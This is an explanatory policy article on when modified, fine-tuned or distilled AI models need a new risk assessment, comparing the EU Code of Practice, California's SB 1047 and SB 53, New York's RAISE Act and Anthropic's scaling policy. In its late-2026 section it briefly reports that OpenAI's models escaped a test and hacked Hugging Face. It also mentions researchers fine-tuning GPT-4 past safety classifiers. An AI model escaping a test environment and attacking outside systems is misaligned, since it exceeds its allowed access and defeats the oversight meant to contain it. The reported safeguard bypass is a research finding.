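- The developer knows enough about its architecture, abilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the developer has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the weights.
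- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions in comparison with the reference model:

- After going through the process of identifying risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark that is at least state of the art, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
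- No known difference between the models could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

When it compares the models, the developer must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

If a model passes, the developer does not need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk. The developer also does not have to give such evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of the Model Report. It must still do its own assessment of the model and explain in the Model Report why the model qualifies.

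Suppose a developer's large model passed its full assessment in January. In April, the developer pre-trains a small model and then trains it on the large model's answers. It plans to offer the small model through its own service, behind the same filters, at a twentieth of the running cost. It runs one benchmark for each risk, with these invented results:

| Risk | Large model | Small model | Similarly safe or safer? |
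|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 71% | 62% | Yes |
| Loss of control | 47% | 39% | Yes, if tests find no worse tendencies |
| Cyberattacks | 58% | 59% | Probably not |
| Harmful manipulation | 55% | 51% | Yes |

The small model scores one point higher on cyberattacks. If each score could be wrong by two points either way, the small model could be five points ahead, and the required safety margin means that the developer should not assume a tie. The small model's low running cost is probably a bigger problem, because an attacker could run 20 copies of it for the price of running one large model and attack many targets at once. The developer may not have considered such an attack in January, and the Code lists scalability among the possible sources of systemic risk. The developer should therefore look for outside evaluators to test the small model's cyber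 abilities, though not necessarily its other abilities.

Now suppose the developer decides to publish the small model's weights, which come without the filters. If the January assessment accepted the biological risk because of those filters, the small model would no longer qualify with respect to that risk either, even though it scores nine points lower. If the assessment instead found that the large model could not give dangerous help even after fine-tuning and without filters, the small model could probably keep its status.

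In September, researchers find a way to get far more dangerous help from the large model, so it can no longer serve as a reference. The developer has six months to find another reference model or do everything it had skipped for the small one. That would be a long time to rely on a comparison known to be faulty. But the small model learned from the large one's answers, so the same method may well work on it. If it does, the developer would have a separate reason to update the small model's report and could not wait six months.

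An original developer can use the comparison much more easily than an outsider can. A company that becomes the provider of an open-weight model by heavily modifying it has the original weights, but usually lacks the other information needed for a full assessment, so it may not be able to use the original as its reference model. A developer can also use any suitable model of its own from before July 2025 as its reference model, even if nobody has assessed that model under the Code. This exemption matters less as those older models fall further behind, because a new model must score no higher than they do.

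### When someone else makes the change

Most outside modifications use far less than a third of the original compute, so the modifier has no duties as a provider, but the original developer still has some. Under the *Code of Practice*, it must test its model using techniques at least as good as those of the attackers it is worried about, which can include fine-tuning. Its safeguards must also be robust enough against fine-tuning attacks, given how it releases the model. After release, it must tell modifiers about any channels for reporting serious incidents. An incident involving a customer's lightly modified version could count as involving a "similar model" and require the original developer to update its own report.

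In effect, the EU makes the original developer responsible for anticipating small modifications, but doesn't require anyone to check them once they are made. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have divided responsibility according to how much the fine-tuning cost. Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, which governments can combine: duties on modifiers, duties on original developers, and no new regulation beyond guidance and clearer liability law.

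Duties on modifiers could range from registering and updating documentation to testing the modified model and restoring its safeguards. The main advantage is that a regulator could act directly against whoever made a dangerous change. Honest modifiers would also know what the law requires of them, and regulators could use even a simple register to see who is modifying which models.

But there are a great many modifiers. Williams and colleagues cite Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models and grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Small companies would find compliance hardest, and some might give up or ignore the rules. Williams and colleagues add that requiring many more safety arguments could lower their quality, because there may be too few experts to write them and regulators would have less time to examine each one. Some modifiers could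 not do the work at all, because a company that fine-tunes a model through the developer's service cannot inspect the model closely and may not realise that fine-tuning has damaged the safeguards.

Regulators could instead require original developers to foresee and limit modifications. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could vet customers, watch for fine-tuning on weapons-related data, share information about the model and build a margin into their safety arguments. Developers could also block fine-tuning that uses more than, for example, 10% of the original training compute unless they make additional checks. Many developers already do some of this, and this approach would keep the number of regulated companies small.

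One objection to holding the original developer responsible for modifications is that no developer can predict them all. Another is that the regulator would have no direct power over a modifier who caused harm. Developers who had to answer for everything their customers did might also ban modifications altogether, which would strengthen their own market position, or store customers' conversations for long periods as proof of monitoring.

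Without new regulation, modifiers would still be subject to tort law, which generally requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Courts can apply it to risks that no legislator foresaw, and it places no burden on people whose modifications turn out to be harmless. But it imposes liability only after harm has occurred, a serious weakness if the harm could be a biological attack. Victims would also struggle to prove that a developer was careless and that this caused the harm, since the developer has most of the relevant information. Governments can issue voluntary guidance quickly, and courts might use it to judge what counts as reasonable care, but someone who removes safeguards on purpose will ignore it.

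Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and requiring original developers to address modifications wherever governments regulate those developers. They would add duties for modifiers only if modified models still caused enough harm to justify them. The plan is cautious, but it relies on evidence that may be slow to appear. They found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, and think this may be partly because harm is hard to trace to a modification.

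They also outline which modifiers a regulator should cover if regulating modifiers becomes necessary. The original model must already be subject to regulation. A modifier is then covered if it has intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or has some other reason to believe that its change could have created an unacceptable risk. These reasons include a warning from the original developer, much better performance at tasks used in a high-risk field, and the use of a large amount of compute. The modifier would have to register, and then show either that the risk is still acceptable, for instance because the original safety argument still holds, or that it has added effective protections.

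Williams and colleagues suggest starting the compute indicator at perhaps 10% of the threshold that brings original models under regulation. If the EU used its 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, the indicator would be 10^24 FLOP. For a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, the one-third criterion is about 1.7×10^26 FLOP, or about 170 times higher.

Unlike the one-third criterion, this test would cover someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals with very little compute. It works less well when safeguards are weakened by accident. Suppose fine-tuning on the hospital-software company's clinical notes weakened the model's refusals without anyone noticing. The company would not have knowingly altered the safeguards, and it might have had no reason to suspect a problem unless the original developer had warned it that such fine-tuning was risky. Any matching duty on original developers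 to share documentation would therefore have to include warnings about dangerous changes.

### Released weights and the developer's own service

A government can reasonably demand more of the original developer if the developer still controls the weights. When customers fine-tune the model through the developer's own service, the developer keeps the weights and can check who the customers are, inspect their training data, test the modified model before anyone uses it and withdraw access later. The European Commission allows that control of the weights may make the developer count as the modifier. If it does, the customer's version is part of the developer's own model, and the developer's continuous duty to assess systemic risk covers it.

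Even then, the developer can miss problems. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. Neither the inspection of the training data nor the classifiers that checked inputs and outputs detected this. A developer with thousands of customers also has to automate most of its checks. But it can at least improve them and apply the improved checks to models it has already modified for customers.

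A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of these options. It can no longer see how people change the model, and it cannot take back their copies, although the *Code of Practice* lists withdrawal and recall among the measures for unacceptable risks. Its licence can forbid people to remove the safeguards, but it can enforce that term only if someone detects the violation. The developer can prevent harm mainly before release, when it can fine-tune the model as an attacker would, leave a safety margin and warn users about dangerous changes. A safety argument for an open-weight model therefore has to hold for the most dangerous modification that the developer can reasonably foresee, so it cannot rely only on filters or easily removed refusals.

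Publishing the weights also strengthens the case for placing duties on those who modify the model. Williams and colleagues point out that someone with the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of a modification than someone who can only fine-tune through a service.

Other industries divide these duties differently. Williams and colleagues describe EU rules under which suppliers of chemicals that could be used in bombs must verify that buyers have a legitimate purpose. Similar rules would suit fine-tuning through a developer's service, where the developer can refuse a customer. In aviation, a company that modifies a certified aircraft needs a further certificate, which covers how the change affects the whole aircraft. Companies that sell modified open-weight models could face a similar requirement. But modified models are easier to hide than modified airliners, because anyone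 with suitable hardware can fine-tune a downloaded model in secret. When that happens, the only safety assessment is likely to be the one the original developer made before releasing the weights.

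## What did California's SB 1047 propose for fine-tuned models, and what do US state laws require now?

SB 1047 would have made the original developer of a very large model responsible for most fine-tuned versions of it, whoever made them. A downstream modifier would have taken over responsibility only by fine-tuning with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California and New York have since passed narrower laws that require a developer to publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Under both laws, the largest developers write their own criteria for what that phrase means. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

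### The test in the final bill

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". An original model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. A model fine-tuned from a covered model became a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers had to calculate the cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company could not avoid coverage by owning cheap chips or negotiating a discount.

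If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, as in the European Commission's example, it performs about 1.8×10^18 operations an hour. At that price, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million and 3×10^25 cost about $34 million, so any fine-tuning run that met the operations test would easily have met the cost test too. The cost test would begin to matter only if the hourly price fell below about 60 cents. For original models, the equivalent price is about $1.78, much closer to the assumed $2. From 2027, a state agency could have revised the operations thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation or a new law, so the bill would have applied only to larger and larger training runs as computing got cheaper.

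Here are three invented fine-tunes of a covered model that took 2×10^26 operations to train, costed at the same $2 an hour:

| Who fine-tunes the model | Operations | Cost | Operations test | Cost test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robotics company | 5×10^25 | $56 million | Passes | Passes | New covered model, with the robotics company as its developer |
| A bank | 2×10^25 | $22 million | Fails | Passes | Derivative, for which the original developer answers |
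| A hospital-software company | 10^22 | $11,000 | Fails | Fails | Apparently meant to be a derivative, but the wording misses it |

The robotics company used a quarter of the original compute. This is below the EU's threshold of a third, so the company would not have become the provider of a new model there.

The bank's model is what the bill called a "covered model derivative". The term included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations. Oddly, copies in the last category counted only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading of the bill, the hospital-software company's model was neither a covered model nor a derivative, and neither was a model fine-tuned with more than 3×10^25 operations at a cost of $10 million or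 less.

A court might have found a way around this, because the legislature asked courts to construe the bill liberally in line with its purposes. A court might have counted a fine-tuned model inside a finished product as a copy combined with other software, but bare weights in a public repository would have been harder to fit into that category. Even for bare weights, the original developer would have had to test for the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning of any size and the removal of safeguards.

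For changes other than fine-tuning, the amount of compute used to make the change did not determine whether the result was a derivative. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to more data. Quantising or pruning a model without further training does not fit that definition, so the result would have been a derivative. A distilled model trained from scratch on a covered model's answers is not a copy of that model, so the bill would have covered it only if its own training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost.

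### Who answered for a derivative

For a derivative below the threshold, SB 1047 left the safety duties with the original developer. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol that included a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes by a model acting with little supervision, or something comparably grave. The protocol also had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications and for the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous one.

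SB 1047 would have required a developer, before releasing a model, to take reasonable care to put in safeguards that would keep the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained that the model or a derivative would cause such harm. Both duties would have applied no matter who controlled the derivative. The developer would also have had to protect derivatives against theft and misuse, be able to shut them down, and report their safety incidents within 72 hours, but only if it controlled them.

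SB 1047 would also have voided any contract that shifted liability to customers in exchange for access to the model. A court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably, which would have partly addressed the subsidiary problem that Williams and colleagues describe. Penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the model in the table, those maximums would have been about $22 million and $67 million.

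Under SB 1047, the developer would not have been responsible for harm unless its creation, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled it. The developer also would not have been responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The bill required less for a developer's own updates. Suppose the company in the earlier example had trained a covered model, and its June version used less than 3×10^25 further operations. That version would have been at most a derivative. The bill required an assessment before the company released a derivative, but it specified an assessment of the covered model. If the company had already sent the attorney general a statement of compliance for the March model, it would not have needed to send another for the June version. It would have had to renew the statement and re-evaluate its safeguards once a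 year, and from 2026 an outside auditor would have checked its compliance annually. A developer with monthly releases could have sent one statement for twelve versions, although the ban on releasing anything with an unreasonable risk would have applied to each.

### How the test changed

As introduced in February 2024, the bill treated any modified copy of a model as a derivative, however much training somebody had added. The original developer would have remained responsible even if another company had retrained the model almost completely. An amendment later that spring stopped counting a model as a derivative if it was fine-tuned with more than 25% of the original model's training compute. The EU's test is also relative to the original compute, but its threshold is a third.

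By the hearing of 18 June, a fixed number had replaced the percentage. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill with the committee's proposed amendments, sets the threshold at 3×10^25 operations and has no cost test for fine-tuning. The threshold barely changed for the smallest covered models, because a quarter of 10^26 is 2.5×10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it fell from 2.5×10^26 to 3×10^25, so responsibility would have passed to the modifier after much less fine-tuning.

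A fixed number is practical because someone modifying a model doesn't need to find out exactly how much compute went into training the original. But it goes out of date, and the committee's version of the bill let a new state division revise it from 2027.

The $10 million test was added last, in the summer. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented it as protection for start-ups that fine-tune open models, because the original developer would remain responsible if they spent less than that. At $2 per chip-hour, it protected nobody whom the operations test did not already protect. It did give founders a figure they could check against a budget, and it would have protected more start-ups if computing became cheaper. But the drafters also put the $10 million condition into the definition of a derivative, where it had the reverse effect. In June, every fine-tune below the operations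 threshold counted as a derivative. In August, those costing less than $10 million no longer met the definition, even though the original developer was supposed to be responsible for them.

Two other changes mattered to anyone who publishes weights. The June version required the protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final bill required reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, which a developer can meet even if someone else later uses the weights to cause serious harm. The final bill also expressly limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, whereas the June definition had applied that limit only to derivatives.

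### The dispute over open weights, and the veto

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that the bill would punish original developers for what others did. Li expected the bill to make companies stop publishing their model weights, which would hurt the academics and small firms that build on those models. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its applications. Ng compared the technology to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that it makes little sense to hold the motor's manufacturer responsible for the bomb.

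The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, and that the required risk assessments resembled what big developers already claimed to do. It told the open-source community to "rest easy" about shutdowns, because developers would have to shut down only the models they controlled. A more basic argument for the bill's approach is that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

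The committee's answer on shutdowns is convincing, at least for the final text. But its points about cost and existing practice do not answer Li's objection, because the developer's duty to guard against dangerous derivatives did cover models fine-tuned by strangers. That duty would have been easy to meet if the model stayed incapable of critical harm even after fine-tuning, but very hard if it was safe only because it refused dangerous requests. Critics saw this as a ban on some open models, though supporters could fairly reply that nobody should publish those models.

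The dispute was mostly about future models. Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8×10^25 operations to train, well below 10^26.

Newsom gave different reasons for the veto. He argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems develop.

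The first of these reasons counts against any trigger based on training cost or compute, including those for fine-tuning, because a small model fine-tuned for virology might be more dangerous than a general model a hundred times its size. But that doesn't justify leaving large models unregulated, and the law Newsom signed a year later also depends on size.

### California's SB 53

After the veto, the Governor convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as a "light-touch" bill that relied on transparency. The law firm ZwillGen lists the provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out, including safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, the ability to shut models down, and penalties based on the cost of compute. SB 53 also dropped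 SB 1047's concept of a derivative.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one that is broadly trained and adaptable) trained using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies". If a developer uses 8×10^25 operations for pre-training and later adds 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1×10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. The definition does not consider cost. The threshold excludes some very capable models, since Kaplan reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

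SB 53 may not cover an outside company that modifies a frontier model. The law places its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The robotics company in the table used only 5×10^25 operations of its own, so it does not seem to be a frontier developer, though its model probably still counts as a frontier model because the original run alone exceeds 10^26.

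One could argue that the count includes the original training run no matter who paid for it, which would make anyone who fine-tuned a large open-weight model a frontier developer. That would bring in thousands of small companies, but the California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening companies that are not at the frontier.

On the narrower reading, SB 53 has a gap like the EU's, but wider. If one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and another adds 2×10^25, the resulting model exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither company has used enough computing to have any duties. A company that modifies another company's frontier model has no duties until it uses more than 10^26 operations itself, over three times the amount that would have triggered duties under SB 1047.

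The original developer has few duties concerning other people's fine-tunes. Under SB 53, letting third parties modify or copy a model counts as deploying it, so a careful developer that publishes weights would consider modification when it assesses catastrophic risk. But the law does not forbid releasing a dangerous model or require safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

### What a "substantially modified version" triggers

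A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The basic report gives a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's languages and kinds of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A "large frontier developer", defined as one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its own safety framework.

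Developers have the same duties for a substantially modified model as for a new one, so calling a release an update does not reduce those duties. They do have a strong incentive to classify an update as not substantial, because then they don't have to produce a report.

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough" to require a report. An earlier California law on documenting training data counts an update as a substantial modification if it materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. A court might look to that law for guidance, but the legislature did not use its wording in SB 53.

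Suppose a large developer made the June version from a frontier model. If its framework defines any clear gain on programming tests as substantial, the developer must publish a report. If the framework covers only models that reach a new capability threshold, the same update may not need one. Either criterion could comply with the law. The developer can also loosen its criteria later if it publishes and justifies any material change to the framework within 30 days. Frontier developers with smaller revenues must also report on substantially modified versions, but nobody has to write criteria for what counts as substantial in their case.

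When SB 53 requires a report, the developer must summarise the assessments it made under its own framework, but the law does not itself require a new safety argument. Large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, so if a framework requires a full assessment of every substantially modified model, the developer must carry one out. If the framework allows reliance on the previous version's tests, the developer can say so in the report. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements gives some protection against developers overstating what they did.

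Developers also need to publish a transparency report only when they deploy the model, which means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A modified version that only the developer's own staff use needs no report, however much more capable it is. Large developers must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

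### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, included a test for distilled models, which neither Californian text contains. The bill text published by the New York State Senate defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, or one distilled from such a model with more than $5 million of compute. It defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The bill had no separate test for fine-tuning.

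At $2 per chip-hour, $6 million buys about 5×10^24 operations, or about 5% of 10^26. A student model trained for that sum would still have counted as a frontier model because of its teacher, so the clause covered distilled models that a compute threshold alone would miss. But developers could have argued for years about whether a student's capabilities were "similar". The Act also placed duties only on large developers, which had to have spent over $100 million on compute, so a start-up whose one big project was a $6 million distillation would have had no duties under it.

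The distillation clause never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with lawmakers, and signed the amending law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed and replaced the original article, removing the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test. A distilled model is now covered only if it passes 10^26 operations, and the text does not mention the teacher's compute.

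New York's RAISE Act copies California's rules on modified models almost word for word. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the threshold, deploying a substantially modified version requires a transparency report, and large developers decide for themselves when a modification is substantial. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also finds that the final version follows California on which models it covers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

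New York may still end up with a firmer rule. Its Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make regulations, and these could in principle define "substantially modified" or set a minimum standard for developers' criteria. The framework must also describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic, words that California did not use. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in that state's law every year but can only recommend changes, according to the National Law Review.

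### The position in late 2026

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress could override all three. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would suspend state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published in September, describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If Congress passed something like the Senate draft, whether a modified model needs a new assessment would matter more than it does now, because the answer could stop a release. Both drafts were proposals,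 and in November *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, treated SB 53 as a law California was still implementing.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law did not cover that hack, and Wiener now regards the narrower approach as a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). California has also adopted standards for independent audits of AI, according to *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (CBS News).

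A public complaint against OpenAI shows how much compliance with SB 53 depends on the wording of a developer's own framework. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promises in its framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it a tier for each. OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and pointed to the evaluations it had published under a different internal framework.

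Neither side based its argument on whether GPT-5.6 was a new model or a modified one. But a framework that promises to assess "each new model" leaves room for that dispute. A developer could avoid it by writing "each new or substantially modified model", as the statute does.

Google came closer to such a dispute in early 2026, when it upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons at length before answering. The upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, but Google released it without safety results. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047, asked where the results were. Google replied that the added capability did not trigger the requirements of its own safety framework, but that it had run additional tests and would share them. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, called both Google's position and the delay unacceptable.

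Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics had missed the real problem. He argued that anyone willing to pay for enough computing could already get such results from existing models, so developers should test each model at high levels of spending from the start. Releasing Deep Think would then change little. thezvi partly agreed, arguing that if users could have built an equally good system themselves, Google should have tested the earlier model that way at its release, and that otherwise Deep Think needed its own tests. The upgrade turned out to run on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google announced shortly afterwards.

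The exchange was about Google's framework, and SB 53 does not settle it. A longer-reasoning mode may leave the weights unchanged, and the statute does not specify whether adding such a mode creates a new "version" of a model. If it does, the law uses Google's own criteria to determine whether the modification is substantial.

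## How do AI developers decide that a new version needs a full assessment?

Developers mostly use their own judgement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each began by requiring new tests when effective compute had grown by a set multiple. All three have since replaced the multiple with phrases such as "significantly more capable", and each decides for itself when a new version meets that description. Anthropic and OpenAI have also added checks that do not depend on how much a model has changed. Anthropic reports on the risks of all its public models every three to six months, and OpenAI reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use and again before releasing it.

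### Anthropic's fourfold step

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

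A company can keep such a promise only if it tests often enough to notice when it is approaching a level. Anthropic therefore committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to detect gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

The policy's tests were supposed to show that a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. If a model with effective compute C passed, the dangerous level was at least 6C. The next test came at 4C, which left a buffer of a factor of 1.5 for anything the first test had missed. In theory, a model could not reach the dangerous level unnoticed between two rounds of testing.

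In October 2024, Anthropic reported in its public log of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities rose fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

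The same entry lists other shortfalls. Anthropic finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests also left out basic elicitation, which means techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. This was probably more serious than the missed deadline, because a model that fails a test without these techniques may pass with them.

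### "Notably more capable"

Version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, split the work in two. In a short preliminary assessment, Anthropic checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. The definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required at least one of these conditions:

1. The model is "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which means "4x or more in Effective Compute".
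2. "Six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods have accumulated."

The first condition expresses a gain in test scores as the increase in training compute that would produce it. Suppose that a pretrained model's score on a set of coding and science tests rises by five points whenever its developer doubles the training compute. The threshold is a fourfold increase in compute, which is two doublings, or ten points. A new model that scores eight points above the baseline does not meet the condition, but one that scores 12 points above it does, even if its developer achieved this with better data and no extra compute.

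Anthropic planned to take this measurement on pretrained models, which would have missed much of the capability gained in post-training. The second condition was meant to cover those gains. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for their effect, and it called finding one an open area of research. Six months is a crude substitute, since one month of intensive reinforcement learning can add more capability than half a year of minor adjustments.

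The six-month condition would usually have applied before effective compute had risen fourfold. Anthropic illustrates a later threshold by supposing that compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. Effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 3 in six, so moving from a three-month to a six-month interval allowed noticeably more progress between assessments.

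Anthropic lengthened the interval because the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). This is plausible, given the elicitation that the teams had left out. Version 2 also dropped the fixed sixfold buffer and a rule on using 1% of compute for elicitation. Instead, Anthropic had to match the effort it expected from real attackers and make informal forecasts of how further training would change the results.

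SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' safety policies, called the 2024 revision a step backwards because it replaced measurable commitments with qualitative ones. The criticism is fair from the point of view of outsiders, who could ask whether Anthropic had kept a sixfold buffer. But Anthropic had just admitted that it could not measure the buffer, so the number offered less protection than it seemed to.

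A model that met the definition went through a demanding process. Anthropic had to do four things:

- map the most likely ways in which someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not draw those skills out, using versions without safety training;
- forecast how the results might change before the next comprehensive assessment.

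Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment within about a month of the model meeting the definition. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the evidence was good enough. If they decided it was not, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards.

If a new model did not meet the definition for a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic's policy required no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order an assessment. If an assessed model was only just below a capability threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute. One strength of this version of the policy was that Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, so two successive doublings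 of effective compute would together have met the definition, though neither would have alone.

### "Significantly more capable", without a number

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on its systems every three to six months. It no longer starts a comprehensive assessment when a model passes a numerical threshold. Between reports, it publishes a discussion of any newly released model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, but the policy does not define "significantly more capable".

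The current text, version 3.4, dates from July 2026. Anthropic commits itself to publish an analysis of an individual model's risks in two situations:

- It publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than all models whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in use inside the company could pose risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all such models. It then has 30 days to publish.

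High-stakes misalignment here means, roughly, that an AI system with wide access could sabotage its surroundings in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. Automated research means AI that could replace or greatly speed up top research teams.

The new arrangement covers things the old one missed. A Risk Report must include every publicly deployed model, however little it differs from its predecessor, so a series of minor updates will eventually appear in a report. Anthropic must also consider a model's propensities, or how it tends to behave, whereas the "notably more capable" standard covered only ability. Version 3.4 also sets a deadline for internal models, which can do damage without reaching customers.

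The largest loss is in what the policy requires once a model meets the trigger. Under version 2, a notably more capable model needed the four-part assessment, and a model that failed it needed stronger safeguards. Under version 3.4, a significantly more capable model needs a published analysis. Anthropic's example is an account of how the model's capabilities and propensities change earlier analyses, and such an account could be thorough or brief. Anthropic still assesses its models, but the policy now gives it much more freedom in how it does so.

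The 30 days start when Anthropic "determines" that an internal model qualifies, not when the model first goes into use. If Anthropic took two months to decide, it would have about three months from first use.

Anthropic can also release and withdraw a model without any Risk Report covering it. Each report describes Anthropic's models as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a report with a coverage date of 1 January appears on 31 January, and Anthropic releases a slightly better model on 2 January. The next report need not appear until the end of July, almost seven months after the release. If Anthropic withdraws the model in June, neither report has to cover it.

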